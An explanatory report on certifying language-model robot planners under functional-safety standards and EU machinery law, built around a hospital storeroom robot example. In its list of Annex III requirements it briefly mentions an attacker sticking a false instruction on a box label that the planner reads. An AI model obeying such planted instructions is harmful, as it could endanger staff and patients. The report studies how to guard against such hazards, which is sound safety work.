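# Certifying Language-Model Planners for Safety-Critical Robots

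## Language-model planners and the meaning of certification

A language-model planner is a large language model, together with its prompt and settings, that turns a person's request into a sequence of robot actions. Robotics researchers began connecting language models to robots this way in 2022. Machines that people already work beside, such as presses and factory robots, must comply with functional safety, an older discipline that requires evidence that the controls protecting people will very rarely fail. Engineers developed its methods for switches, valves and conventional programs. These methods are hard to apply to a planner because it composes a new plan for every request, and nobody wrote down the rules it uses to do so. It is unclear whether a planner itself can be certified, or only the robot around it.

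An example robot, with a wheeled base and one arm, fetches supplies in a hospital storeroom. Nurses, porters and cleaners use the same aisles. The robot has eight skills, meaning ready-made actions a plan can call: go to a place, read a label, open a drawer, close a drawer, grasp an item, put an item down, wait, and ask a person for help. Its planner produces 20 plans an hour.

### From request to plan

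Suppose a nurse asks for two boxes of 5 ml syringes at the handover table. The robot's software first assembles a prompt containing fixed instructions, the eight skills with the arguments each one accepts, usually a few worked examples, the nurse's request, and a description of the scene. In the simplest case that description is also text, and it lists which shelf holds each item according to the stock database, where the robot is standing, and what the gripper holds. If somebody moved the syringes yesterday and the database still puts them on shelf 3, the planner starts from false information. The model then generates an answer, which a small conventional program converts into calls such as "go to shelf 3", "read the label", and "grasp the box". The robot runs the first call, the skill reports success or failure, and the software either continues down the list or prompts the model again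 with an updated scene description.

The model's output differs between designs and determines what an assessor can inspect before the robot moves.

In the most restricted design the model picks from a fixed list. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a kitchen robot of this kind and named the method SayCan. At each step the language model gives every skill on the list a probability of being a useful next step for the instruction. A separate learned function estimates the probability that the robot would complete that skill if it tried now. The software multiplies the two and runs the skill with the highest product:

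$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $\ell_\pi$ is the text label of skill $\pi$, $i$ is the instruction, $s$ is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill completes. To use invented numbers for the storeroom, the model might assign 0.6 to "grasp the syringe box" and 0.3 to "go to shelf 3". With the robot still at the door, the grasp has a 0.05 chance of success and the drive has a 0.95 chance. The products are 0.03 and 0.285, so the robot drives. The software then appends the chosen skill to the prompt and repeats the procedure until "done" has the highest product.

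Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills in seven families, used the more dependable ones, and evaluated the robot on 101 tasks in a real kitchen. Weighting skills by their chance of success nearly doubled performance over versions without the weighting. The fixed list of skills is attractive for safety because the planner cannot invent a motion. But the success estimate measures whether the robot will do what the command describes, not whether doing it is safe. In training, an attempt counted as a success if two out of three people who watched the video agreed that the robot had followed the command. If the command named the wrong drug, a clean grasp of that drug would still count as a success.

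A planner can also write a program. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Google's robotics group gave a model a few example commands with matching Python code and had it write new code for new commands. The code calls perception functions ("where is the box?") and control functions ("move the gripper here"), and it can contain loops, conditions and arithmetic. If the code calls a function that does not exist, the system prompts the model again to define it. Programs handle quantities and geometry better than lists of skill names do. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that models write for physical machines, cites a success rate of 80% for the generated programs against 64% for a natural-language planner on long tasks with unfamiliar instructions.

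A planner that writes code has a much larger space of possible behaviour than one that selects from predefined skills. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), another survey, describes the code in such systems as the control interface itself. Engineers can go through eight skills with known arguments one by one, but they can't go through every program that combines those skills freely. An assessor can read a program before it runs, but this doesn't fully show what the robot will do because, as *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) notes, code is discrete and symbolic while physical execution is continuous and partly random. For example, a line of code that moves the arm 40 cm forward looks the same whether or not a porter's shoulder is in the way. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have been running general-purpose coding agents on robots since 2026. These agents inspect a failed attempt, edit the program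 and run it again, so the program that is running may not be the one somebody reviewed.

A more conservative approach is to use the language model as a translator. In *LLM+P* (2023), the model converts a request into a problem file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for starting facts, goals, and actions with preconditions. A classical planner, a conventional search program, then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the system translates the result back into ordinary language. The planner will not, for instance, schedule a grasp before the robot has reached the shelf, if the file states that precondition. In the paper's experiments, this method found optimal solutions for most problems, while language models planning alone failed to produce even a workable plan for most. Those models date from early 2023, so the gap is probably smaller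 now.

That correctness is relative to the file. If the model writes "10 ml" where the nurse asked for 5 ml, the search returns a plan that is correct for the file but leads to the wrong box. Files can also fail in more obvious ways. Li and colleagues describe a system called ViLaIn whose PDDL files had correct syntax at least 99% of the time, but in its hardest domain only 58% of them led to a plan that passed a validating program's check, which took place before any robot moved.

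In the last common design, the model makes no complete plan in advance. It issues one structured tool call, such as "grasp, item 3B", and receives the result before choosing the next call. This suits a storeroom where items are often out of place. However, an assessor has no complete sequence to check before the robot starts, only a transcript afterwards, and so has to rely on checking each call as it comes. A series of individually harmless calls can still add up to harm. For example, Li and colleagues relay a warning from the developers of FAEA, a system that puts a standard coding agent in charge of a robot, that persistent retries can be hazardous near people.

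All these planners differ from vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions. A VLA told to fetch syringes would output movements of the arm and wheels, without an intermediate step such as "go to shelf 3" that someone could read and reject in advance. Planners and VLAs are often used together. Li and colleagues describe Harness VLA, a system in which a language-model planner calls a VLA as one of its skills.

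### The layers below the planner

Several layers of control turn an instruction such as "grasp the box on shelf 3" into arm movement. The first is the skill, a hand-written routine or learned policy that locates the box and picks a grip. Below it, a motion controller computes a path and sends commands to the motors many times a second. Each layer can fail even when the one above it is correct. For example, a valid plan can call a skill that drops the box, and a skill can finish its motion without achieving the task.

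The safety-rated controls operate beneath both and separately from them. On the storeroom robot, these would be a laser scanner that watches the floor around the base, a safety controller, and circuits that cut power to the motors and apply the brakes. They do not process the plan, so if the scanner detects someone too close, the robot stops regardless of what was planned. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a handbook on machine controls from Germany's statutory accident insurance, describes such a safety function as a chain from sensor to logic to actuator. The standard functions it lists for electric drives include "safe torque off", which removes the energy that could turn a motor, and "safely-limited speed", which prevents the drive from exceeding a set speed.

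The separation has to hold in software too. DGUV's handbook forbids non-safety programs to overwrite safety-related variables or outputs, and safety signals must keep priority over everything else. It gives a logical OR as an example of a forbidden link. If the storeroom robot released its brakes whenever either the scanner or the planner reported that the way was clear, a single wrong sentence from the language model could start the robot moving with a person in front of it.

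This arrangement covers some dangers much better than others. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, distinguish physical safety, which concerns harm to people, objects and the robot, from semantic safety, which concerns hazardous instructions, misunderstood goals and omitted constraints. Semantic hazards come from what an action means in its setting. For example, a hospital robot that delivers the wrong drug may kill a patient even if it drives smoothly, grips gently and keeps a safe distance from people. Kim and colleagues warn that making one layer safer does not necessarily make the whole system safe. The laser scanner, for example, has no information about drugs, so improving it would not prevent the wrong delivery.

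### Hazard, risk and failure

In functional safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the robot's moving base or a heavy box held at head height. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability, which depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether people could get out of the way. A dangerous plan is one that would lead to harm if the robot carried it out and nothing stopped it.

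A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. An example is stopping the robot when a person comes too close, which is called a protective stop. The risk determines how dependable a safety function must be. DGUV's handbook reduces this to three questions: could the injury be irreversible, are people in the danger zone often or for long periods, and could they avoid the accident? *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, counts exposure as low if people spend no more than a twentieth of the operating time in the zone and enter it no more than once every 15 minutes. Staff in a shared storeroom would exceed that threshold on most days.

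A failure can be random or systematic, depending on its cause. A random failure happens when a part wears out or breaks, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a transistor fails. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but data on many identical parts give a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software that is in the product from the start. Replacing the broken part with an identical one fixes a random failure, but fixing a systematic one requires a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating method or the documentation. DGUV's handbook adds that good failure figures don't help if the designers overlooked something fundamental, for example that customers would use the product in the wrong environment.

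Verification checks that a piece of work meets its specification. In machine control, this includes calculating whether a safety function is as dependable as the risk assessment required. Validation checks that the function suits its actual purpose. The storeroom robot's stop could pass verification because it halts the wheels within the specified 80 cm, but fail validation because porters step out from behind shelves 50 cm away.

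Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process or system meets all the requirements of a named scheme. Companies such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL issue certificates for functional safety, and in most countries a national accreditation body checks their competence and impartiality. Many machines are sold without such a certificate because the law often allows the manufacturer to assess the machine and declare that it conforms. According to ZVEI's guide, application software does not need certification, because the two main standards for machine controls do not separately require it. The testing it needs depends on the project as a whole. A certified planner would therefore be unusual even if the planner were ordinary code.

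### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Two scales grade how dependable a safety function is. The performance level (PL) runs from a to e, and the safety integrity level (SIL) runs from 1 to 3 in machinery, though other industries also use SIL 4. Both are based on PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. DGUV's handbook describes the 2015 edition of the PL standard, but the PL bands below also match the 2023 edition, as reproduced in Certifico's *EN ISO 13849 Sicurezza Sistemi di Comando* (2025).

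| PL | PFHD (per hour) | SIL | Average time to one dangerous failure, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 (DGUV) or none (ZVEI) | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | more than 1,140 years |

The disagreement about PL b is less serious than it looks. PL b's numerical range falls within SIL 1, and DGUV's figure shows it there, while ZVEI's conversion table leaves the PL b cell empty.

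To find the PFHD of a whole safety function, engineers add the values of the parts in the chain. Suppose the storeroom robot's protective stop uses a scanner at 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a safety controller at 1 × 10⁻⁸ and drive circuits at 6 × 10⁻⁸. The sum is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which falls in the band for PL d and SIL 2, although each part alone would fall in the band for PL e. Each value is based on facts about the hardware: the expected lifetime of the components, whether there is a second channel in case the first fails, what share of possible failures the self-tests detect, and what the designers did about events that could disable both channels at once. ZVEI's guide calls the PFHD a necessary condition for a performance level, and a designer who has the number still has to show adequate measures against mistakes.

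### Why the number does not fit a planner

Software does not wear out, so its failures have systematic causes, and according to ZVEI's guide developers must do everything possible to avoid them. The standards' requirements for safety software therefore mainly concern how people develop it. Under the V-model, developers work from a safety specification through system design and module design to code, then carry out module tests, integration tests and validation. Each test checks one level of the design. Someone independent of the author must do the validation, and the code must be readable, understandable, testable and maintainable.

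A language model fits this scheme badly. Its developers trained it on a vast body of text, and nobody specified how it should handle a request for syringes and then coded that behaviour. People can test the model, but they cannot read it in the sense the standards intend. The parts around it, however, are ordinary software and can go through the V-model. They include the program that converts the model's answer into skill calls, the list of permitted skills, and any plan check (a separate program that accepts, repairs or rejects a plan against written rules).

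A planner can give different plans for the same request, so its mistakes look random from outside. An engineer could therefore measure how often it produces a dangerous plan and convert the result to an hourly rate. At 20 plans an hour, a planner that produces one dangerous plan in 10,000 would produce 0.002 per hour, or one every 500 hours. This rate is 2,000 times the upper limit for PL d. To get below the limit, the planner would have to produce fewer than one dangerous plan in 20 million.

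The arithmetic gives a sense of scale, but it does not produce a PFHD. A planner's rate of dangerous plans depends on what people ask, how they phrase it and what the scene description contains, whereas a relay's failure rate is roughly a property of the relay and its load. If the hospital starts stocking two drugs with similar names, the planner's rate could rise suddenly with no change to the planner. IEC 61508, the general standard behind the SIL scale, has a measure per demand instead of per hour, which seems closer to how a planner works. But that measure applies to functions that are needed at most once a year, and the storeroom planner is used every three minutes.

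Using two copies of a language model also doesn't help in the way that duplicating hardware does. Two relays in series protect against one of them welding shut, because they seldom fail together, but two copies of a model given the same misleading stock entry may well make the same mistake. The standards already cover this problem for much simpler electronics. ZVEI's guide generally rules out pairs of complex, similarly designed standard components, because designers often cannot show that they are free of built-in faults or that the pair would detect those faults.

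When the storeroom robot's planner sends the base towards a porter, the protective stop has to act. The dangerous plan is then a demand on a safety function rather than a failure of one. Designers of machine safety functions already assume frequent demands, so for collisions a poor planner mostly causes extra stops, and the assessor can treat it much as she would treat a careless operator. This works only where a safety function detects the hazard. If a plan calls for the wrong drug, no sensor on the robot trips, and only the planner's own correctness protects the patient unless someone adds another barrier. A developer who relies on the planner there has in effect given it a safety function, and would have to defend a performance level for a trained model. The alternative is to find, for every hazard a plan could create, something other than the planner that prevents the harm, and to certify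 the robot on that basis.

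## The laws and standards that apply

In the European Union, a new machine like the storeroom robot has to comply with the Machinery Directive of 2006 if it reaches the market before 20 January 2027. From that date, it has to comply with the directive's replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. Robots that reached the market under the directive may stay on sale. An assessor starting on the storeroom robot in October 2026 would therefore work from the new regulation, unless the robot could reach the market within about three months.

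The regulation also covers people who build machines for their own use. A hospital engineering department that bolted an arm to a mobile base and connected a language model would have the manufacturer's duties. Research machines are exempt, but only for temporary use in laboratories, so the exemption probably wouldn't cover a trial in a working storeroom.

### Machine learning in safety functions

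Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but six categories need an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two, points 5 and 6 in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Point 5 covers safety components sold separately. Point 6 covers systems built into a machine, and the outside assessor examines only the built-in system, not the whole robot.

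A planner falls under point 6 only if it ensures a safety function. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that fulfils a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Choosing which shelf to visit is not a protective measure. But if the developer adds a second language model to reject plans that would deliver the wrong drug, that model is a protective measure, so it is more likely than the planner to need outside assessment. The developer can avoid this by using a conventional plan check instead.

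The regulation does not define the other condition, "self-evolving behaviour". Read narrowly, it covers only systems that keep learning after they go into use. Read broadly, it also covers models whose parameters are fixed after training, which describes most deployed models. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broad reading because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes, in its view, from learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it stands to gain from the broad reading, and it does not name the experts whose interpretations it relies on.

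The wording seems to favour the narrow reading. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise over a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, which makes little sense for a model that never changes. It also prohibits hazardous changes to rules that the machine generates in its "learning phase". However, the purpose of the list suggests a broader reading. The European Commission can add a category to Part A when it carries a serious risk and lacks suitable harmonised standards, or when the methods for assessing a new technology's risk are uncertain. Both conditions plausibly hold for fixed neural networks too. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a cautious manufacturer would plan for outside assessment of any trained model that performs a safety function.

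A planner's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay fixed. If the storeroom planner writes notes about failed grasps and reads them back in later prompts, its plans will change over the months. The coding agents that Li and colleagues describe, which rewrite a robot's program after a failed attempt, are even closer to self-evolving behaviour in the narrow sense.

### Requirements for autonomous control

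Keeping the planner out of safety functions removes the need for outside assessment under point 6, but the robot still has to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. One of them is that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, whatever technology the control system uses. A language model will sometimes make errors, so the developer has to show that something else prevents each error from becoming hazardous.

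Other general requirements affect a planner in less obvious ways:

- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazard. The storeroom robot reads labels and passes the text to its planner, so someone could stick a false instruction on a box.
- Losing the network connection must not create a hazard. This matters if the language model runs on a remote server and the connection drops while the arm holds a heavy box.
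- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. If the developer relies on a particular prompt for safety, the prompt arguably belongs in that record.

Annex III adds requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic and varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and must allow the machine to be corrected at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs safety functions, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep each record for a year. If a planner is limited to eight skills and a fixed list of locations, a conventional program can enforce the limits of the task by rejecting any other skill or location. The developer of a planner that writes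 free-form Python would first have to work out what the limits are.

The regulation also requires such a machine, where relevant, to tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. A language model can readily generate an explanation, but it may not match the plan the model generates. It would be safer for a conventional program to announce the actual skill calls, for example "going to shelf 3, then lifting a box", even if that gives operators little explanation of why.

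Because the storeroom robot drives itself, it also has to meet the requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. It must either work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect nearby people and obstacles. Nurses use the same aisles, so this robot needs the detection devices. Where the risk assessment calls for remote supervision, the supervisor may only start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the robot must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The robot's own control system must still perform the safety functions when the supervisor sends a command.

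None of this deals well with semantic hazards. Annex III defines an exposed person as someone in a danger zone, which is any area in or around the machine where people are at risk. That covers a porter in the aisle, but it doesn't obviously cover a patient three floors up who could die from receiving the wrong drug because of the robot's mistake. The regulation's general aim of protecting health may well extend to her, but its detailed requirements concern hazards such as moving parts, falling objects and electricity. An assessor who only worked through Annex III could miss the storeroom robot's most serious hazard.

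### The AI Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 added a second set of rules for AI in machines. It places extensive requirements on AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including some safety components of regulated products. Machinery was originally in Section A of the Act's Annex I, where these requirements apply directly, so a manufacturer could have had to satisfy both the Act and machinery law for the same component.

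The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to Section B. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, mainly the one that determines which systems are high-risk. The Commission must write the substantive requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data, technical documentation and monitoring after sale.

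This leaves a gap of about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, when the Machinery Regulation's own provisions on autonomy will apply but the added AI requirements may not yet. During that time, manufacturers can follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once they are available, and their high-risk AI will be presumed to conform. The law firm Cooley advises machinery companies to watch the delegated acts for the requirements that will apply to them. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, stresses that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the real effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. Developers can't design to these requirements until they are written, but it would be unwise to assume they will be light.

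The AI Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or efficiency do not count unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

Whether the storeroom planner is a safety component depends on the rest of the robot. The robot has a protective stop, so the developer can argue that a planner malfunction does not endanger a porter in the aisle. But if nothing checks which drug the gripper is holding, the planner is a safety component, even though the developer sells it as a convenience.

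That alone does not make it high-risk. The machine must also need third-party assessment because of risks to health and safety, which depends on Part A of the Machinery Regulation and the disputed meaning of "self-evolving". Read literally, the two laws could leave a planner with fixed parameters out of the high-risk category because the Machinery Regulation does not require third-party assessment, even if the planner could endanger patients and counts as a safety component under the AI Act.

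### Robot standards and US practice

The law sets objectives, and manufacturers usually show that they have met them by following technical standards. Three robot standards or projects are relevant, though none fits the storeroom robot perfectly.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was published in a new two-part edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application and the cell in which the robot works. If someone buys a robot arm and puts it to a new use, a Part 1 certificate does not show that the finished application is safe. An assessor might still use Part 1 for an arm in a hospital storeroom, even though the storeroom is not a factory.

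ISO 13482 covers service robots and is the closest match to a machine that fetches things for hospital staff. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and would help with the moving base.

ISO 25785-1 is a standard in development for robots that need active control to stay upright, including humanoids, four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. Cutting the power, which is the usual safe response, can make such a robot fall on someone. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, said in a talk that ISO approved the project in May 2025, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). The experts are drawing its scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482 and ISO 3691-4. The storeroom robot would be outside that scope because its wheeled base is stable.

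Franklin also pointed out that standards are not law, but that companies have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification. This is particularly true in the United States, which has no counterpart to the EU's CE marking for machines and no federal agency that approves industrial robots before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration mainly regulates employers, through rules on machine guarding and a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Robot buyers commonly ask for compliance with ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American adoption of ISO 10218. The technical work for the storeroom robot would be much the same in Boston as in Barcelona, but in Boston the hospital would bear more of the legal responsibility for the workplace.

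### Why a neural network does not fit IEC 61508-3

The robot standards rely on functional safety standards for the controls. The general one is IEC 61508, and its software requirements, set out in IEC 61508-3, follow the V-model. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) counts more than 50 documentation requirements for code that conforms to IEC 61508-3.

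ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, lists five problems that learned functions cause for verification and validation. All five are easy to find in the storeroom planner.

Developers cannot fully specify a language-model planner in advance. They can specify that the robot must never carry an open sharps container, but they cannot write down the correct plan for every sentence a nurse might say. They also cannot separate one behaviour from the rest, because the same parameters produce every plan. In a conventional program, an engineer can test the module that handles medicines and leave the others alone, but retraining a language model on drug names could change how it handles ladders.

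Test coverage is limited too. Engineers measure coverage of ordinary code by counting the statements or branches that their tests execute. A neural network performs much the same calculations for every input, so full coverage in that sense is almost no evidence that it behaves correctly, and there are too many possible requests to test them all. The network's behaviour on untested requests is hard to predict from the tested ones, since "bring the blue box" and "fetch the blue box" could in principle produce different plans. Conditions also change over time, so older tests may no longer represent current requests.

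Retraining the model on field data may reduce some of these errors, but TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because the function gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

A planner that writes code produces a conventional program, but that program must still meet these standards if it performs a safety function. Ladkin's quick answer to whether code developed by a language model can meet them is "no". The storeroom planner would write a new program every three minutes, and nobody could supply the more than 50 kinds of documentation required for each one. Code that decides which shelf to visit does not need to conform to IEC 61508-3 if a separate safety controller can always stop the motors.

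### TR 5469

Existing standards offer little for learned functions, so ISO/IEC wrote TR 5469 to help developers decide where AI can go in a system with safety functions. It gives information and options, but a developer cannot get a certificate by following it. It distinguishes three uses of AI: operating inside a safety function, controlling equipment while conventional safety functions protect people from it, and helping engineers design and develop a safety function. In the storeroom, a trained vision model that triggers the protective stop would be inside a safety function. The planner is an example of the second use, because it controls the robot while the laser scanner protects people. A language model that drafts rules for the plan check would be a development tool.

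The report then grades AI by its effect on safety. The usage levels run from A1 to D:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Storeroom example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A vision model triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A model warns technicians that the scanner window is dirty |
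| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can then make decisions automatically | A model writes part of the stopping software |
| B2 | Helps in development, without creating a function that makes such decisions | A model suggests test cases |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly | The planner's routes change how often the protective stop has to act |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect it, because it is well separated | A model writes the weekly stock report |

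A second scale, the technology class, describes how well anyone can assess the AI. Developers can build and review Class I technology, such as a very small, fully analysable model, under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but developers can identify the properties it needs and show by other methods that it has them. For Class III technology, nobody has yet found a sufficient set of methods. TR 5469 combines the two scales into a qualitative ranking of risk, so the same model can be acceptable in one use and unacceptable in another.

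For collisions, the storeroom planner is at level C rather than level D. Although the protective stop works regardless of the plan, the planner's choice of routes and times affects how often people and the robot meet, and therefore how often the stop has to work. A planner that kept sending the robot through the busiest aisle at shift change would use up a safety margin that the designers had meant for rarer events.

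For wrong-drug errors, the planner's level depends on whether anything else checks the item. If nothing does, the planner is doing the job of a level A1 system without having been built as one. A general-purpose language model in that role would be hard to place in a better class than Class III, because its developers cannot identify methods that would show it names the right drug often enough. Adding an independent check would move the planner back towards level C.

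For technology that cannot be shown to comply directly with the existing standards, the report offers the three-stage realization principle: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and processing inputs to generate outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties that matter for their application, such as robustness or transparency, then select methods for achieving them and set acceptance criteria.

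The principle assumes that someone can inspect all three stages. A company that trains a small network on its own pictures of hands near a blade can do this. The storeroom developer has probably bought access to another company's language model and has never seen the training process or most of the training data. The developer controls only the prompt, the worked examples, perhaps some extra training, and everything that happens to the output. Most of the usable evidence for this planner would therefore come from the third stage, through limits on the output, monitoring and system tests.

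IEC 61508 recommends reducing risk first by safer design, then by guards and protective devices, and last by information for users. TR 5469 is also limited to AI in the second step. It gives no method for first-step measures such as restricting the planner to eight skills or keeping drugs out of the storeroom, though these may be the most effective measures the developer has.

### Two views of neural networks in safety systems

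A more detailed successor, the TS 22440 series, is in preparation. According to the British standards body BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety committees is writing it, and it covers the same three ways of using AI. A comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, ended on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early stage and can still change a great deal. An assessor can read the drafts for ideas but can't yet certify against them.

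The work on TS 22440 has brought out two seemingly opposed views. One is that a neural network cannot meet IEC 61508-3. Ladkin wrote in July 2025 that nobody he knew who was working on the standard's third edition saw any way for a deep network to do so. The other is that a network can still be used in a safety-critical system if conventional parts around it monitor it, switch to another controller when something is wrong, or keep its outputs within safe limits. TR 5469 discusses all of these measures.

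According to Ladkin, many of the people who hold the first view are also writing TS 22440, which is to describe how developers may use such enclosed networks. The two views are compatible because one concerns the network as safety software and the other concerns a system that contains it. Ladkin's post informally reports his acquaintances' opinions, and a committee's final text may differ from its members' opinions. But the position described in the post is consistent with TR 5469, and no published method contradicts it.

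If the enclosure can catch every dangerous output from the storeroom robot's network, the safety argument doesn't have to rely on the network, and the assessor can evaluate the enclosure as conventional equipment. A scanner and brakes come close to this for collisions. If the enclosure misses some dangerous outputs, safety depends on the network in those cases, and the objection about IEC 61508-3 applies in full. For example, a check that the robot carries only items from the approved stock list would not catch it carrying the wrong approved item. Catching that error would require independent information about what the nurse ordered.

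### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It suits unusual technology because the developer can explain why a particular combination of measures is enough, instead of showing that each part followed a prescribed process.

For the storeroom robot, the main claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe when it delivers sealed supplies within one storeroom during staffed hours. The developer would divide this into claims about individual hazards. The claim about collisions would rest on the PFHD of the protective stop, measured stopping distances and tests with people stepping out from behind shelves. The claim about wrong items would need other evidence, such as trials of a barcode check. Each claim also depends on assumptions, for example that nobody covers the scanner. The developer has to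 write these down and say who will notice if they stop being true.

UL 4600 is the best-known standard for safety cases of autonomous products. The American standards organisation UL published the first edition in 2020, mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard requires developers to build a safety case that addresses long lists of topics and known pitfalls, including machine learning, but it does not prescribe a particular sensor, algorithm or failure rate. After release, developers have to track indicators to see whether the safety case still holds. An independent assessor checks whether the case is complete and well supported.

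This flexibility is also the main objection to safety cases. The people who write a safety case usually want to sell the product, and they can easily construct a persuasive argument for a conclusion they have already reached. The independent assessment and the lists of pitfalls reduce this problem, but they don't supply missing evidence. UL 4600 lets the storeroom developer claim that the planner will choose the wrong drug less than once in a million requests, but she then has to support that claim. A safety case does not replace compliance with EU law, although its argument and evidence could form much of the file that the manufacturer needs for the Machinery Regulation.

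### What existing certificates cover

Readers of recent announcements about certified AI robots can easily overestimate what the certificates cover. According to Mantis Robotics' press release *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), the MR-1 is the first fast industrial arm to receive safety certification for work without a fence. The arm lifts 5 kg and can move at up to 10 m/s. SGS Fimko, the Finnish branch of the testing company SGS, certified it to ISO 10218-1 and to ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels (PL). Mantis reports 47 built-in safety functions, all at PL d, and a ranging system that detects nearby objects so that the arm can adjust its speed.

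If these claims are right, the certificate covers substantial protection against high-speed collisions. Mantis credits the result partly to "Physical AI" but does not say whether a trained model performs any of the 47 functions, and it does not mention a language-model planner. Customers set up the arm's tasks with separate software that needs no coding. The certificate is for Part 1 of ISO 10218, so it does not cover the safety of a particular installation. A customer who connected a planner to the arm would keep the protection against collisions, but would have no certified protection against the planner choosing the wrong object.

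Chip maker NVIDIA makes claims about the computer that runs a robot's software. Its Halos for Robotics platform includes a processor section, separate from the main computer, that NVIDIA describes as "SIL 3 capable", meaning that designers can use it in a SIL 3 safety function if the rest of the function also qualifies. NVIDIA also says that the base operating software is certified to automotive safety standards, and that one version keeps AI programs and safety-critical programs in separate virtual machines. This separation would help a developer isolate a planner, but it does not make the planner's output more dependable. NVIDIA says it leads the groups working on IEC 61508 and TS 22440, so it has both expertise and a commercial interest in these rules.

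Neither company describes a certificate for a language-model planner. Two announcements can't show that no such certificate exists, but the certified items are detection and stopping functions, hardware and base software, as the standards would lead one to expect. An assessor who receives a planner-driven robot with a certificate should check which safety functions it lists and treat any hazard those functions don't address as not yet assessed.

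## Deciding what the planner may be relied on for

A hazard analysis shows what a robot's safety depends on. The basic method for machinery comes from ISO 12100, which covers both assessing and reducing risks, as *Towards safety4.0* explains. The developer lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, chooses measures to reduce it, and assigns each measure to a component. If no other component can prevent a particular harm, the robot relies on its planner to prevent it, whether or not anyone intended that.

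### The storeroom robot's hazards

Published lists of robot hazards are a reasonable place to start. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, sorts industrial robot hazards into eight types, including collisions, crushing, and parts that fly off when a gripper fails. It also mentions that a mobile robot could drive into a worker. But none of the eight types would prompt an assessor to consider the risk of a robot picking the wrong drug.

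To find semantic hazards, the developer can go through the skills instead. For each one, she asks what would happen if the robot did it to the wrong object, in the wrong place, at the wrong time, too often, or not at all. Even "wait" could be hazardous if the robot did it in front of a fire exit. Chemical engineers have long used similar guide words to examine their plants. Eight skills and five questions give 40 cases, which a few people could discuss in a day.

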